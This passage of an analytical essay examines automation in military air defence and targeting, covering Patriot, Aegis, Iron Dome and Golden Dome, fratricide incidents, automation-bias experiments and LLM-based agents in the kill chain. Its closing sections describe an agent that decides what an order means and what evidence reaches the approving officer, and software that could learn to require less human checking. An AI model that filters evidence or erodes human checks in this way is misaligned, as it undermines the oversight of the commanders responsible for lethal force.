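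The US Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s for use against aircraft. It moved towards automatic operation when new software, late in that decade, enabled it to intercept ballistic missiles. Watts and Bode quote John Hawley, a specialist who worked on the system's development, as saying that such engagements are "too complex and time-limited for direct, in-the-loop human participation." Three people operate the control station, the only crewed part of the battery. They may face both ballistic missiles, which leave no time for discussion, and unidentified aircraft, which leave some, and the same computer classifies both.

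Descriptions of Iron Dome differ widely and are nearly useless unless they specify the operating mode. The Pentagon said in 2020 that a person was always in the loop, while some analysts have called the system fully autonomous. An Israeli official more helpfully described it early on as designed to operate either way.

Human approval may involve very little, as an incident in March 2018 showed. Heavy machine-gun fire from Gaza resembled a rocket launch towards the Israeli community of Zikim, and Iron Dome fired three salvos of interceptors. General Zvika Haimovich, who commanded Israel's air defences, said that the system had been over-sensitive and that "we had five seconds to decide." He also insisted that there had been no human or technical error. That makes sense if the operators' task was to confirm any credible threat rather than to act as a check on the machine. With five seconds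 and no independent view of Gaza, they could hardly do more.

In this case the mistake wasted some interceptors. Haimovich said that Israel wanted to maximise defence and accepted the downsides. That policy is reasonable over a country's own territory when the radar has picked up a bullet, but worse when the object might be an airliner.

### The accidents

| Date | What happened | Deaths | Who or what fired | Main fault |
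|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 July 1988 | USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 | 290 | The captain gave the order | The crew misidentified the aircraft and misreported its altitude |
| February 1991 | A Phalanx on USS *Jarrett* malfunctioned while defending USS *Missouri* | None | The gun, in automatic mode | The machine engaged the wrong object |
| June 1996 | A Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down a US A-6 aircraft | None | An officer, with the gun in manual mode | The officer gave the order too early |
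| March 2003 | A Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado | 2 | The crew approved the launch | The machine classified the aircraft as a missile |
| April 2003 | A Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 | 1 | Reportedly the machine, in automatic mode | The machine tracked a missile that did not exist |

Iran Air 655 is the deadliest case and has the best public record. The *Vincennes* carried the Aegis system, and Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared the investigation would discredit it. The investigation largely vindicated Aegis instead. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (Fogarty, 1988) reconstructed the event from the ship's data tapes, which contradicted the crew's accounts.

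The airliner took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used, while the *Vincennes* was in a gun battle with Iranian boats. A sailor checked the aircraft's transponder and at one point received a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The equipment did not follow the aircraft automatically, and the sailor had left its range setting on the airfield, so the reply may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The crew labelled the contact an F-14. One officer suggested it might be commercial, but nobody in the ship's command centre challenged the label.

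Captain Will Rogers heard of the contact about four minutes before firing. He asked for permission to engage at 20 miles, then held off because the ship had detected no military radar signals from the aircraft. In the last minute and a half, a petty officer repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. It was climbing, as the petty officer's own console showed. The officer advising Rogers had the same information on his console but passed on the report without looking at it. When the aircraft was about nine miles away, with less than a minute left to decide, Rogers ordered two missiles fired.

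The investigators called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which people convinced that an attack is under way may reject data that doesn't fit and perceive data that does. This human failing mattered most, since the radar had measured the altitude correctly.

Procedure and design also made this failing more likely. The large screens used by the senior officers could not show changes in a contact's altitude. Rogers had moved the ship's best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, and a less experienced officer took over the original post. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, concluded that this change had removed a double check on the sailors' reports. Rogers also practised "command by negation", in which subordinates act unless the commander objects. He was therefore partly on the loop of a system made of people, and he depended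 on their reports much as he would have depended on those of an automated system.

The generals and admirals who reviewed Fogarty's report disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. Crist thought that the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was probably not decisive, because an attacker could also have approached at the aircraft's real altitude and the contact was still closing and ignoring warnings. Crowe added that nobody can double-check every piece of data in battle. That is true, but the advising officer could have checked the altitude with a glance at a screen. In the two seconds that might have taken, the aircraft, flying at five or six miles a minute, would have covered about a fifth of a mile.

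The crew's version also persisted after the emergency. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares Crowe's first public account, that the aircraft was diving outside its air corridor, with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside it. The Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone. It promised to modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

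If Aegis had been set to fire by itself only at low-flying anti-ship missiles, it probably would not have fired at the airliner, which was above 13,000 feet. It probably would have fired if the rule had covered any unidentified aircraft that was closing and not answering, which are roughly the criteria Crowe relies on in his defence of Rogers. The case is therefore poor evidence either that machines are safer than people or that a machine ran out of control. It does show that people can make the wrong decision even when the sensor is accurate.

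The two Phalanx accidents are useful to compare because they involved the same type of gun in different modes. By the usual account, the *Jarrett*'s gun targeted a cloud of metal strips that the *Missouri* had released to decoy an Iraqi missile, and a few rounds struck the battleship. The software was designed to detect a certain kind of radar echo and had no information about the friendly ship behind the cloud. Five years later, the *Yugiri*'s gun locked on to an American aircraft instead of the practice target it was towing. Watts and Bode cite a review board's finding that the gunnery officer ordered fire before the aircraft had left the area the gun could reach. The gun again targeted the wrong object, but a person could have prevented this accident by following the exercise procedure and waiting.

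### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot shootings are harder to categorise, because machine, crew and procedure failed together. Watts and Bode date the first to 24 March, but the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry dates it to the night of 22–23 March, as the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. The inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its flight path fitted the criteria for one. The criteria were broad, and the Army had not tailored them to the missiles Iraq was likely to have.

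The Tornado's IFF transponder was probably not working. The battery lacked the communications equipment to receive a wider picture of the air traffic, and its crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system. They believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and followed their procedures. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. A person approved the launch, but this was almost no safeguard because everything the crew knew about the aircraft came from the computer that had misclassified it.

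On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot responded by attacking the battery. On 2 April, another battery shot down the F/A-18. Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018) describes a crew who saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile and were ordered to make their launchers ready. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. If this account is right, the people involved thought they would still have a chance to decide whether to fire.

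In a 2005 report on Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged that largely automatic operation, by crews who had learned to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack. But in Iraq in 2003 there were few enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. If the computers had mistaken only one flight in 5,000 for a missile, they would have reported eight false missiles, perhaps as many as there were real ones. The board recommended more operator involvement, better identification and a better shared picture of the airspace.

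This seems to me the most useful of the official findings. More generally, a classification rule has no fixed reliability in the sense a commander cares about.

Settings that are nearly always right during a missile barrage may be wrong half the time when many friendly aircraft are flying.

A Buk missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. Watts and Bode found conflicting reports about how automatic the launcher was at the time. They cite a Ukrainian officer who said that when the identification friend or foe (IFF) system got no response, telling civilian from military aircraft depended on the operator's expertise and experience.

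### When nobody fires

People can also die when a crew holds fire. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS *Stark* in the Persian Gulf with two missiles, killing 37 sailors, while the ship's Phalanx remained on standby and did not fire. According to Crowe's review of the Iran Air case, commanders then received revised rules stressing that they did not have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rogers was working under those rules 14 months after the attack. Rules that reduce the risk of firing too late can easily increase the risk of firing at the wrong target, and vice versa.

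Active protection systems on tanks are the clearest cases in which waiting for human approval would prevent an interception. These systems detect an incoming rocket or missile and destroy or deflect it close to the vehicle. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds could stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away. A person would need more than 300 milliseconds just to notice the warning. All 17 models in their survey therefore carry out the whole sequence without human approval.

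Israel used one of these systems, Trophy, on its Merkava tanks in Gaza in 2014 and reported far fewer losses of armoured vehicles than in Lebanon in 2006. The two wars differed in other ways, so Trophy can't explain the whole reduction. A rule requiring a person to approve each shot would have made the system useless. The survey mentions a report that its use in 2014 caused no civilian casualties. In 2017 the US had not yet fielded such a system, partly because of the danger to people nearby. It has since fitted Trophy to some of its own tanks.

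The evidence that ships and missile batteries must intercept faster than people can decide comes mostly from calculating the time available. Patriots intercepted several Iraqi missiles in 2003, but Watts and Bode do not record which of the Patriot launches a person approved. The calculation is still persuasive for a fast anti-ship missile, particularly for a salvo. It is much less persuasive for the hundreds of Houthi drones that warships have shot down in the Red Sea, many of which were slow enough to leave minutes for a decision.

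The drone attack on Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, is ambiguous evidence for automation. On 28 January 2024, a one-way attack drone killed three soldiers there and wounded more than 40. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, write that it arrived as a friendly drone was returning and that nobody fired an interceptor. They count this as a failure to tell the two drones apart.

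If so, automatic fire alone would not have helped. A machine that misidentified the attacker as the friendly drone would not have fired either, and one set to shoot at anything doubtful might have destroyed the friendly drone as well. Losing that drone would have been better than three deaths. A commander who expects attacks and has only unmanned aircraft nearby could sensibly accept that risk in advance, but the same setting would be reckless beside a runway used by transport planes.

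Gopalaswamy and Dant contrast Tower 22 with a case in which no one had the authority to act. In December 2023, drones flew over Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not determine their purpose. Seventeen nights was ample time for people to decide, so slow human reactions did not cause the delay.

### Golden Dome and who moves the slider

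Golden Dome, the largest current plan for automatic air defence, is an American programme to protect the whole country from missiles with a network of sensors, satellites and interceptors, some of them in orbit. In January 2026 its director, General Michael Guetlein, named basic command and control and integrating interceptors as top priorities for the next two years, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. The first large tests that summer focused on software and new links between sensors and shooters, as DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports.

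An interceptor in orbit can reach a missile only while the missile's engines are burning, and only if its orbit brings it close enough. Suppose the engines burn for three minutes, satellites need 45 seconds to confirm the launch, and the nearest interceptor needs two minutes to arrive. That leaves people 15 seconds to decide whether to fire. In a large attack, they would have the same 15 seconds for hundreds of missiles, while the software also had to assign interceptors to missiles and identify decoys.

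Sherman (2025) reports in *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says* that Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, concluded from such timelines that the system must make its decisions without human input. Guetlein's public position is more flexible. According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, he said on 14 September 2026 that command and control can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and can become steadily more automatic as the threat accelerates.

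Gopalaswamy and Dant accept that no chain of command could handle thousands of tracks in time, but they object that Guetlein "describes a slider without deciding who moves it." Somebody has to decide who declares that the threat has accelerated, which engagements the system then takes on by itself, and which it must refuse. The rules must also cover what happens when an object looks like both a launch and a piece of debris, or when an enemy has learned what moves the slider. Gopalaswamy and Dant regard machine speed as a policy rather than a setting, and want the rules written and rehearsed before the first interceptor enters service.

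The objection is strongest for a surprise attack, which by definition begins in peacetime. If the system still requires human approval when the first missiles are launched, someone must switch it to automatic in the same few seconds that were too short to approve a shot. Commanders could let the software switch itself, for example when it detects more than a certain number of launches in a minute. But then the system was never fully under human approval, because commanders had already given it permission to fire. Or they could switch it early, on an intelligence warning, and leave it on automatic through a crisis that may pass without an attack. Each choice is defensible and compatible with Guetlein's statement.

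Gopalaswamy and Dant offer Israel's Home Front Command as a model. Its sirens can sound within seconds of a radar detection, with no person in the chain. People set the rules in advance, and thousands of real launches have tested them. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a false siren sends people to a shelter for a few minutes, while a false interception in orbit could destroy another country's space rocket, perhaps with a crew aboard. Golden Dome will also have no comparable supply of real attacks to learn from. Gopalaswamy and Dant write from the viewpoint of the industry that hopes to build this decision software, and they want the government to order it, but their questions would need answers whoever won the contract.

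Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) describes a US Army plan to define what human operators do at every terminal in an IBCS control centre or launching station, then identify the data behind those functions. The Army aims to have more autonomous units ready after 2027. Tasks like interrogating a transponder or reading out an altitude are easy to list, but it is harder to list something an operator may do once in a career, such as suggesting that a contact everyone else calls a fighter might be an airliner.

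## The argument that routine decisions pass from people to machines

No army announced that it was taking people out of counter-battery fire or air defence. Engineers and staffs automated a calculation, then a message, then a recommendation, and in a few systems the shot itself. One explanation is that people hand a decision to a machine once it has become routine. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

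1. Many targeting decisions repeat, with similar inputs and nearly always the same answer.
2. Someone can write such a decision down as a rule.
3. Waiting for a person to decide costs time, and the opponent exploits it.
4. So armed forces stop asking a person case by case.
5. Better sensors and classifiers (software that sorts objects into types) make more decisions look routine.

The conclusion is that people leave the chain gradually, without any single choice to remove them. It depends heavily on the fifth premise, because if that premise were false, the process would stop once forces had automated the easy cases.

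Feldman, Dant and Massey (2019) defend a stronger version of this argument in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems*. They expect AI in the kill chain to lead "inevitably to a fully automated, always on system" unless a treaty prevents it. In their account, a person at first works closely with the machine, then supervises it, then only switches it on within limits of time and place, and finally just studies the records afterwards. They compare evenly matched forces to two fighters at close quarters, who must strike by reflex because stopping to think would leave them exposed.

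### A routine decision or a routine setting?

The same decision can be routine in one place and difficult in another, as the wedding gunfire in Bosnia and the Patriot shootings of 2003 showed. A rule written for one setting therefore depends on someone noticing when that setting has changed, and that judgement is not routine.

A long record of approvals is also weaker evidence than it looks. If an officer has approved 1,000 requests in a row and was right every time, the share of requests that deserve refusal could still be as high as about three in 1,000, at 95 per cent confidence. The staff may not know that the officer was right, since they often never learn what the shells hit.

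Whether three mistakes in 1,000 justify checking every request depends on the stakes. Checking is worthwhile if:

share of mistaken requests × chance of catching one × harm of a mistaken strike > cost of checking one request

If a reviewer catches half the mistakes, a check is worthwhile only when the harm from a mistake is more than about 670 times the burden of the check, which is mostly delay. A commander might reasonably skip the check where shells fired by mistake would land in an empty field and keep it where they would hit a village, even though the rule is equally accurate in both places.

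Reviewers are probably less likely to catch a machine's mistakes as those mistakes become rarer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a review of earlier experiments in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Machine errors can also repeat, because a faulty rule makes the same mistake at every battery that uses it, whereas ten officers will tend to make different ones. A reviewer who misses the first few repeated errors may still be worth having if they notice the pattern.

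The second premise is narrower than it needs to be. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so a machine can take over a decision without anyone writing down a rule. However, this also leaves no written rule that people can check for omissions.

### Is the person the slow step?

In the US Army War College paper *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff describe a bottleneck that AI creates. Software could search satellite images of the area around an enemy base in seconds and report possible targets, potentially thousands of them. If an analyst must re-inspect each one, the targets wait in a queue.

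If ten analysts have 1,000 detections to check and each check takes one minute, the last target waits about 100 minutes, almost all of it in the queue. Doubling the number of analysts would halve the delay, and so would better software that sent them half as many detections. For the final authorisation, Lowrance and colleagues suggest letting several officers approve attacks and letting a busy headquarters pass targets to a quieter one. With all of these remedies, a person still decides each case.

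Extra staff cannot help against a fast anti-ship missile, because there may not be time for even one person to decide. The third premise is therefore sound for much of air defence. It is often wrong for counter-battery fire, where the officer decides in seconds and the longer delay comes from clearing the airspace, which can take minutes.

### What has kept people in the chain

The US Army's artillery procedures are an exception to the fourth premise because they still gave people jobs that the software could do. Similarly, Lowrance and colleagues report that leaders typically confirm with airspace managers that a mission is clear, even though the software can check this. Leaders probably do so because they doubt that the software has the latest positions, not on principle, so the habit could fade as the data improves.

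Commanders also have selfish reasons to keep some control. A machine that fires at the wrong things wastes ammunition, gives away the guns' position and may kill the commander's own troops. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, an article about armed drones that accompany piloted aircraft, treats adequate human control as a matter of military usefulness as well as ethics.

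Official policy is a looser restraint. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) quote a Pentagon requirement that weapons let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander could meet this requirement without approving each attack.

Habit, distrust and self-interest have slowed automation without a treaty, which counts against Feldman and colleagues' word "inevitably". But this restraint dates from decades in which American forces mostly fought opponents who could not exploit slow staff work. Feldman and colleagues' prediction concerns war between evenly matched opponents, in which a commander's own interests may favour fewer checks. They don't welcome this outcome, and end by suggesting that regulation and prohibition may be the better answer.

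### How a case comes to look routine

Lowrance and colleagues propose software that sets how much checking each target gets. Nine rules combine the classifier's confidence that it has found a target with the commander's tolerance for risk, which is set with something like a volume knob. People verify every step if both are low, while the software does everything up to the final authorisation if both are high. A person always gives that authorisation. For values in between, the software blends neighbouring rules so that a tiny change in confidence doesn't abruptly change the level of checking.

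A commander fighting in a city might turn the knob down to keep more human checks, while one whose troops are about to be overrun might turn it up. Turning it up could remove several checks from hundreds of targets at once, without the commander considering any target individually. This is close to the gradual departure that the argument predicts, but turning the knob is also a visible choice that the army could record and later question.

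Lowrance and colleagues warn that a classifier trained on exposed vehicles in summer may make mistakes on half-hidden ones in winter. Classifiers can give wrong answers high confidence scores, in which case the software would treat an unfamiliar object as routine. The score also covers only the object, so the next piece of software would treat two detections marked "launcher, 92 per cent" alike, even if one launcher is in a field and the other is beside a bus stop.

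Better sensors can also make decisions look less routine. A sharper camera may reveal the bus stop and turn an easy approval into a hard one, if the picture reaches someone who can act on it.

### One radar, one gun, three arrangements

A radar might detect a mortar firing from a farm track, with a howitzer able to hit it. The same equipment could be used under three procedures. In the first, an officer must approve each shot. In the second, the howitzer fires after 20 seconds unless the officer vetoes it. In the third, the howitzer fires at once under a rule that an officer set three weeks earlier for any mortar detected in the area with no friendly troops within 500 metres.

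| | Officer approves | Officer can veto | Rule set three weeks ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person decides | Whether to fire at this mortar now | Whether to stop an attack that will otherwise happen | Whether to fire at every mortar that meets the conditions |
| If the officer's screen fails | The gun stays silent | The gun fires | The gun fires |
| If a patrol reports an ambulance beside the mortar | The officer can refuse | The officer can veto if the report arrives within 20 seconds | The gun fires unless someone has already suspended the rule |
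| If six detections arrive together and each takes 15 seconds to review | The officer reviews all six, the last after 90 seconds | The officer finishes one review before the gun is free to fire at all six | Nobody reviews any |

On a quiet day, all three arrangements may produce the same shot at the same mortar. Douer and Meyer find that approving and vetoing can give a person the same influence over the outcome, because an attentive officer with the same information would make the same choice either way. But their model leaves out time. If the officer is too busy to respond or the screen fails, an attack that needs approval will not happen, while one that the officer can only veto will go ahead.

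The officer who set the rule also made a real decision. It was possibly better informed in some respects, because the officer had time to study maps, consult a lawyer and ask other units, but the officer could not take the ambulance into account.

### Moving the decision to the people who write the rules

According to the main rival to the five-premise argument, people are still in the chain but have moved to an earlier point, where they draw zones, set thresholds and define categories. On the US Navy's Aegis warships, for example, Feldman and colleagues report that a board of officers and senior enlisted sailors reviews the mission before each deployment and prepares packages of automatic behaviour that the captain can activate. The board can argue, consult and test its rules, which nobody can do when a missile is 30 seconds away. It also leaves a record, and the same rule applies on every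 watch, however tired the crew is.

On this reading, whoever sets a threshold decides about many targets at once. A commander might let software pass targets to the next step at 80 per cent confidence instead of 90. If 200 detections fall between those scores and the software is wrong about 15 per cent of them, the commander has let through about 30 more mistakes without knowing which ones they will be. Whoever defines a category has similar power. An engineer who labels training pictures may decide whether a lorry carrying pipes resembles a rocket launcher, probably without thinking of this as targeting.

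These people do exercise power, as the rival reading holds, but its assumption that somebody made the decision as a whole is less convincing. One officer may draw the zone, another may set the threshold, and a contractor may define the category, all months apart. Each choice may be sensible, yet nobody may have considered what the combination would hit.

Moving a decision to a machine amounts to removing it if no rule-setter considered the fact that should have settled the case and nobody had the job of noticing it. The 500-metre condition moves the check for friendly troops, because someone thought about that danger and the machine looks for it. The decision about the ambulance was removed if the rule-setters never thought about passing vehicles, but if they discussed that risk and accepted it, they made a decision, perhaps a bad one.

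A rule is close to an ordinary order if the officer who issues it has seen that day's reports and it expires that night. If it is still in force three weeks later, it rests on information that may no longer be true. Commanders can keep the decision with people by setting rules to expire soon, checking what has been hit under them, and naming someone who must suspend them when conditions change.

### The person who only approves

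Automation may also leave a person in place with little to do. Feldman and colleagues describe an operator who must quickly identify a large, slow aircraft that claims to be civilian. The system could declare it hostile, declare it friendly, show the raw data or offer a ranked list of options. If the top option on the list is usually right, the operator will learn to pick it without reading the others, especially under time pressure, and become a "rubber stamp", even though the list seems to leave the most room for the operator's judgement.

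Douer and Meyer offer a way to measure this. Their formula gives the human share of an outcome as:

human share = H(outcome, given the machine's classification) ÷ H(outcome)

H stands for entropy, a measure of unpredictability. The human share is zero when an observer can predict every outcome from the machine's classification, and 100 per cent when the classification does not help predict the outcome. If a machine recommends attacking half of its detections, an officer who follows its advice 95 per cent of the time has a share of about 29 per cent, and one who follows it 99 per cent of the time has a share of about 8 per cent.

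In the simulated weapon system that Douer and Meyer analyse, the person's share falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as good as the person at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero above three times as good. The model assumes a perfectly rational person who knows how good the machine is, so a low share may reflect a sensible choice to defer rather than laziness or automation bias. The share rises again, to 40 or 50 per cent, if the person and the machine's designers differ greatly over how bad each kind of mistake is.

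Because the formula averages over all cases, it undervalues a rare but important refusal. An officer who overrules the machine once in 1,000 cases has a share of about 1 per cent, even if that one refusal saves a busload of people. An army could better judge such an officer's value by adding known mistakes to the queue and counting how many the officer stops.

*Jacobin's Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* makes the harsher charge that the new arrangements preserve "just enough procedural 'human control' to deflect responsibility". The article reviews *AI, Automation, and War*, for which the sociologist Anthony King interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli military-technology world. King himself thinks AI supports people's decisions and does not replace people. Both could be right, since a person may keep the job but lose influence over the result. The charge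 about motive is harder to prove. Armies may keep an approving officer to deflect blame, but they may also do so because they expect surprises or worry about the law. Douer and Meyer share part of the concern, warning that designers may include people merely to satisfy regulations.

### What experiments show about automation bias

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a pictured aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

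Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent for those in the middle and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI leads to overconfidence in it. But changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake. Participants got an average of only 2.65 of five practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to advice.

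Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, against 9.0 per cent for the public. These figures are low partly because they are shares of all trials, including those in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice alone, Kahn and colleagues estimate 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment did not test the effect of training, and the public had taken the test three years earlier.

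Cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice at nearly the same rate, in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials respectively. Judging from the trial counts, these figures appear to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so they are weak evidence of distrust. Kahn and colleagues add that rejecting correct advice can do as much harm as following wrong advice.

People deferred far more in the two simulated drone-strike experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. A robot gave a random opinion, and participants chose again before deciding whether to fire a missile.

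The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but when it disagreed with them, they reversed their identification in 58.3 per cent of cases in the first experiment (135 people) and 67.3 per cent in the second (423 people). Their accuracy in those cases fell from an initial 72.1 per cent to 53.8 per cent in the first experiment, and from 65.0 per cent to 41.3 per cent in the second.

These rates are not directly comparable with the cadets', because Holbrook and colleagues count only disagreements. It probably also matters that people could compare the picture with a guide in the easier aircraft rounds, but had to rely on memory in the drone task because the mark had disappeared. Holbrook and colleagues did not try to reproduce real military procedures, but an officer who receives a coordinate and no picture is in a similar position.

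Laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias among trained staff. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks (2025)* counts nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers with no stake in the task, while all four that did not find bias used experts on tasks suited to their work. The evidence for bias was much weaker in studies that combined experts with realistic tasks.

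People also defer to human advisers. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with either a robot or a human adviser. They then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imagined war. After advice to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot adviser changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, and 28 of those 30 changed again. The study had no group without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers simply because they were asked again. Still, the results give little reason to think that a human adviser would leave an approving officer more independent than a machine would.

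Training can't solve all of this. Kahn and colleagues warn that standing procedures may require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case, even an officer with no automation bias would approve the algorithm's mistake.

### Agents that interpret the order

The zones and thresholds of older systems at least stay as people set them. Davidovic (2026), in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, argues that agents built on large language models change this. Such an agent receives a goal in ordinary language, breaks it into steps, uses tools such as databases and sensors, checks the results and continues until it determines that the goal is met. A commander might ask it which of several trucks holds a hostage. The agent could then send a drone for a closer look, weigh conflicting reports and draw on its memory of earlier searches without a further order.

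Davidovic is concerned that the agent decides what the order means, which evidence is good enough and when to consult a person. Even if the commander writes "ask me when the evidence is weak", the agent may decide what counts as weak. Davidovic therefore requires, as a minimum, that human judgement be part of the explanation of why this target was hit and not another. Davidovic thinks agents that combine battlefield data for lethal attacks fail this test.

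Davidovic answers three objections. The first is that people exercise judgement when they design and test the agent. Davidovic responds that the agent's sub-goals and memories change, so the result is too far from anything the designers intended. The second is that people can supervise the agent, but Davidovic replies that they would need another AI to keep up with it. The third is that a person still takes the final decision. Davidovic compares that person to a prosecutor who relies on a police officer who left out the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor signs the charge, but the officer's selection of evidence explains the charge. Davidovic calls final sign-off in such cases "window-dressing".

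The analogy shows convincingly that whoever selects the evidence can decide the outcome. But commanders have always depended on subordinates who filter reports, as the captain of the *Vincennes* did, and a prosecutor can send the officer back with questions. The argument is therefore strongest where the approving officer has neither the time to ask what the agent left out nor an independent source to consult. Davidovic also recommends keeping some controls that no language model interprets. A fixed requirement to stop and ask before every attack would give people back control over when the agent asks for approval, but not over what it shows them.

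The argument is conceptual, and Davidovic acknowledges that it is unclear how far such agents have reached the battlefield. But the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for developing agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and soon afterwards the Pentagon's innovation unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language.

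Lowrance and colleagues suggest a later version of their system that would learn by trial and error how much human checking to require, with penalties when a person had to correct its past decisions. If officers approved decisions out of habit, they would correct very few, and the software would learn to require less checking. The army would need to test whether those officers catch known mistakes before treating a lack of corrections as agreement.

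## Extending automation to vehicles, buildings and people

A missile flying at a warship is unusually easy for a machine to recognise, because few other objects approach that low and fast. There is also seldom anyone nearby except the crew it threatens. Armed forces now also use software to find and rank targets on the ground, where these advantages mostly disappear.

### Five differences from an incoming missile

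| | Missile in flight | Vehicle | Building | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How distinctive is the target? | Very, because of its speed and path | Fairly for a tank, much less for a lorry | The outline reveals little about present use | Hardly at all without a uniform or a visible weapon |
| Who may be nearby? | Usually nobody, apart from other aircraft | Other traffic, people at the roadside | Occupants and neighbours | Family, colleagues, passers-by |
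| How fast does the situation change? | Within seconds | Within minutes | Use changes over months, occupancy by the hour | Within minutes |
| How long could a person take to decide? | Seconds | Minutes, or longer if a drone is watching | Usually days | Often hours or days |
| What does a wrong attack cost? | Often a wasted interceptor, at worst an airliner | The people in and around the vehicle | Possibly everyone inside | A life, and often the lives of people nearby |

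Missile defence and strikes on buildings differ most clearly in the time available for a decision. A warship's crew may have 13 seconds to decide how to respond to a fast missile, and they cannot extend that time. A building does not move, so if a staff has only seconds to approve a strike on one, its commanders have usually chosen that pace, perhaps to surprise the enemy with a large opening attack or to catch somebody who is about to leave. These may be good reasons, but a commander can weigh them against the value of a longer check.

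Recognition is harder on the ground too. A tank has a distinctive shape and gives off heat, but Russia and Ukraine both use the T-72, so identifying the model correctly would not show whose tank it was. A person in ordinary clothes may show no visible sign of being a lawful target. Some people may be lawful targets because they belong to an armed group, which no camera can detect, so software has to infer membership from phone records, contacts and movements.

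Counter-battery fire falls somewhere in between. The radar recognises a shell in flight fairly reliably, but it provides no information about the ground where the return fire lands.

### Weapons that search for vehicles

Engineers tried to automate attacks on vehicles long before the current interest in AI. In 1984 the US Army began work on the BAT, or Brilliant Anti-Tank, a small gliding munition. A long-range missile would release 13 of them over an area where the Army expected an armoured column. Each BAT detected engine noise with microphones on its wings, glided towards it, and then used an infrared seeker to select a vehicle and steer into it. The soldiers who fired the missile chose only an area and a time, and might never learn which vehicles the BATs had selected.

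A weapon that searches an area has to distinguish targets from other objects, so its error rate depends heavily on what else the area contains. The Wren torpedo, by contrast, homed on a ship its crew had chosen.

Suppose a weapon's software recognises a rocket launcher 90 per cent of the time and mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a launcher. The table shows what it would mark on average in three situations.

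| Situation | Launchers marked | Lorries marked | Share of marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homing on one chosen launcher with three lorries close by | 0.9 | 0.03 | About 3 per cent |
| Searching a district with one launcher and 200 lorries | 0.9 | 2 | About 69 per cent |
| Searching a military column of 50 launchers with two lorries | 45 | 0.02 | About 0.04 per cent |

The software is identical in all three situations. The BAT's designers had something like the third in mind, a Soviet armoured force moving up behind its own front, where almost every heavy engine would belong to the enemy. A searching weapon could be quite discriminating there. But it can't detect when it is in the wrong setting, and if the column has left before the weapon arrives, it may find something else.

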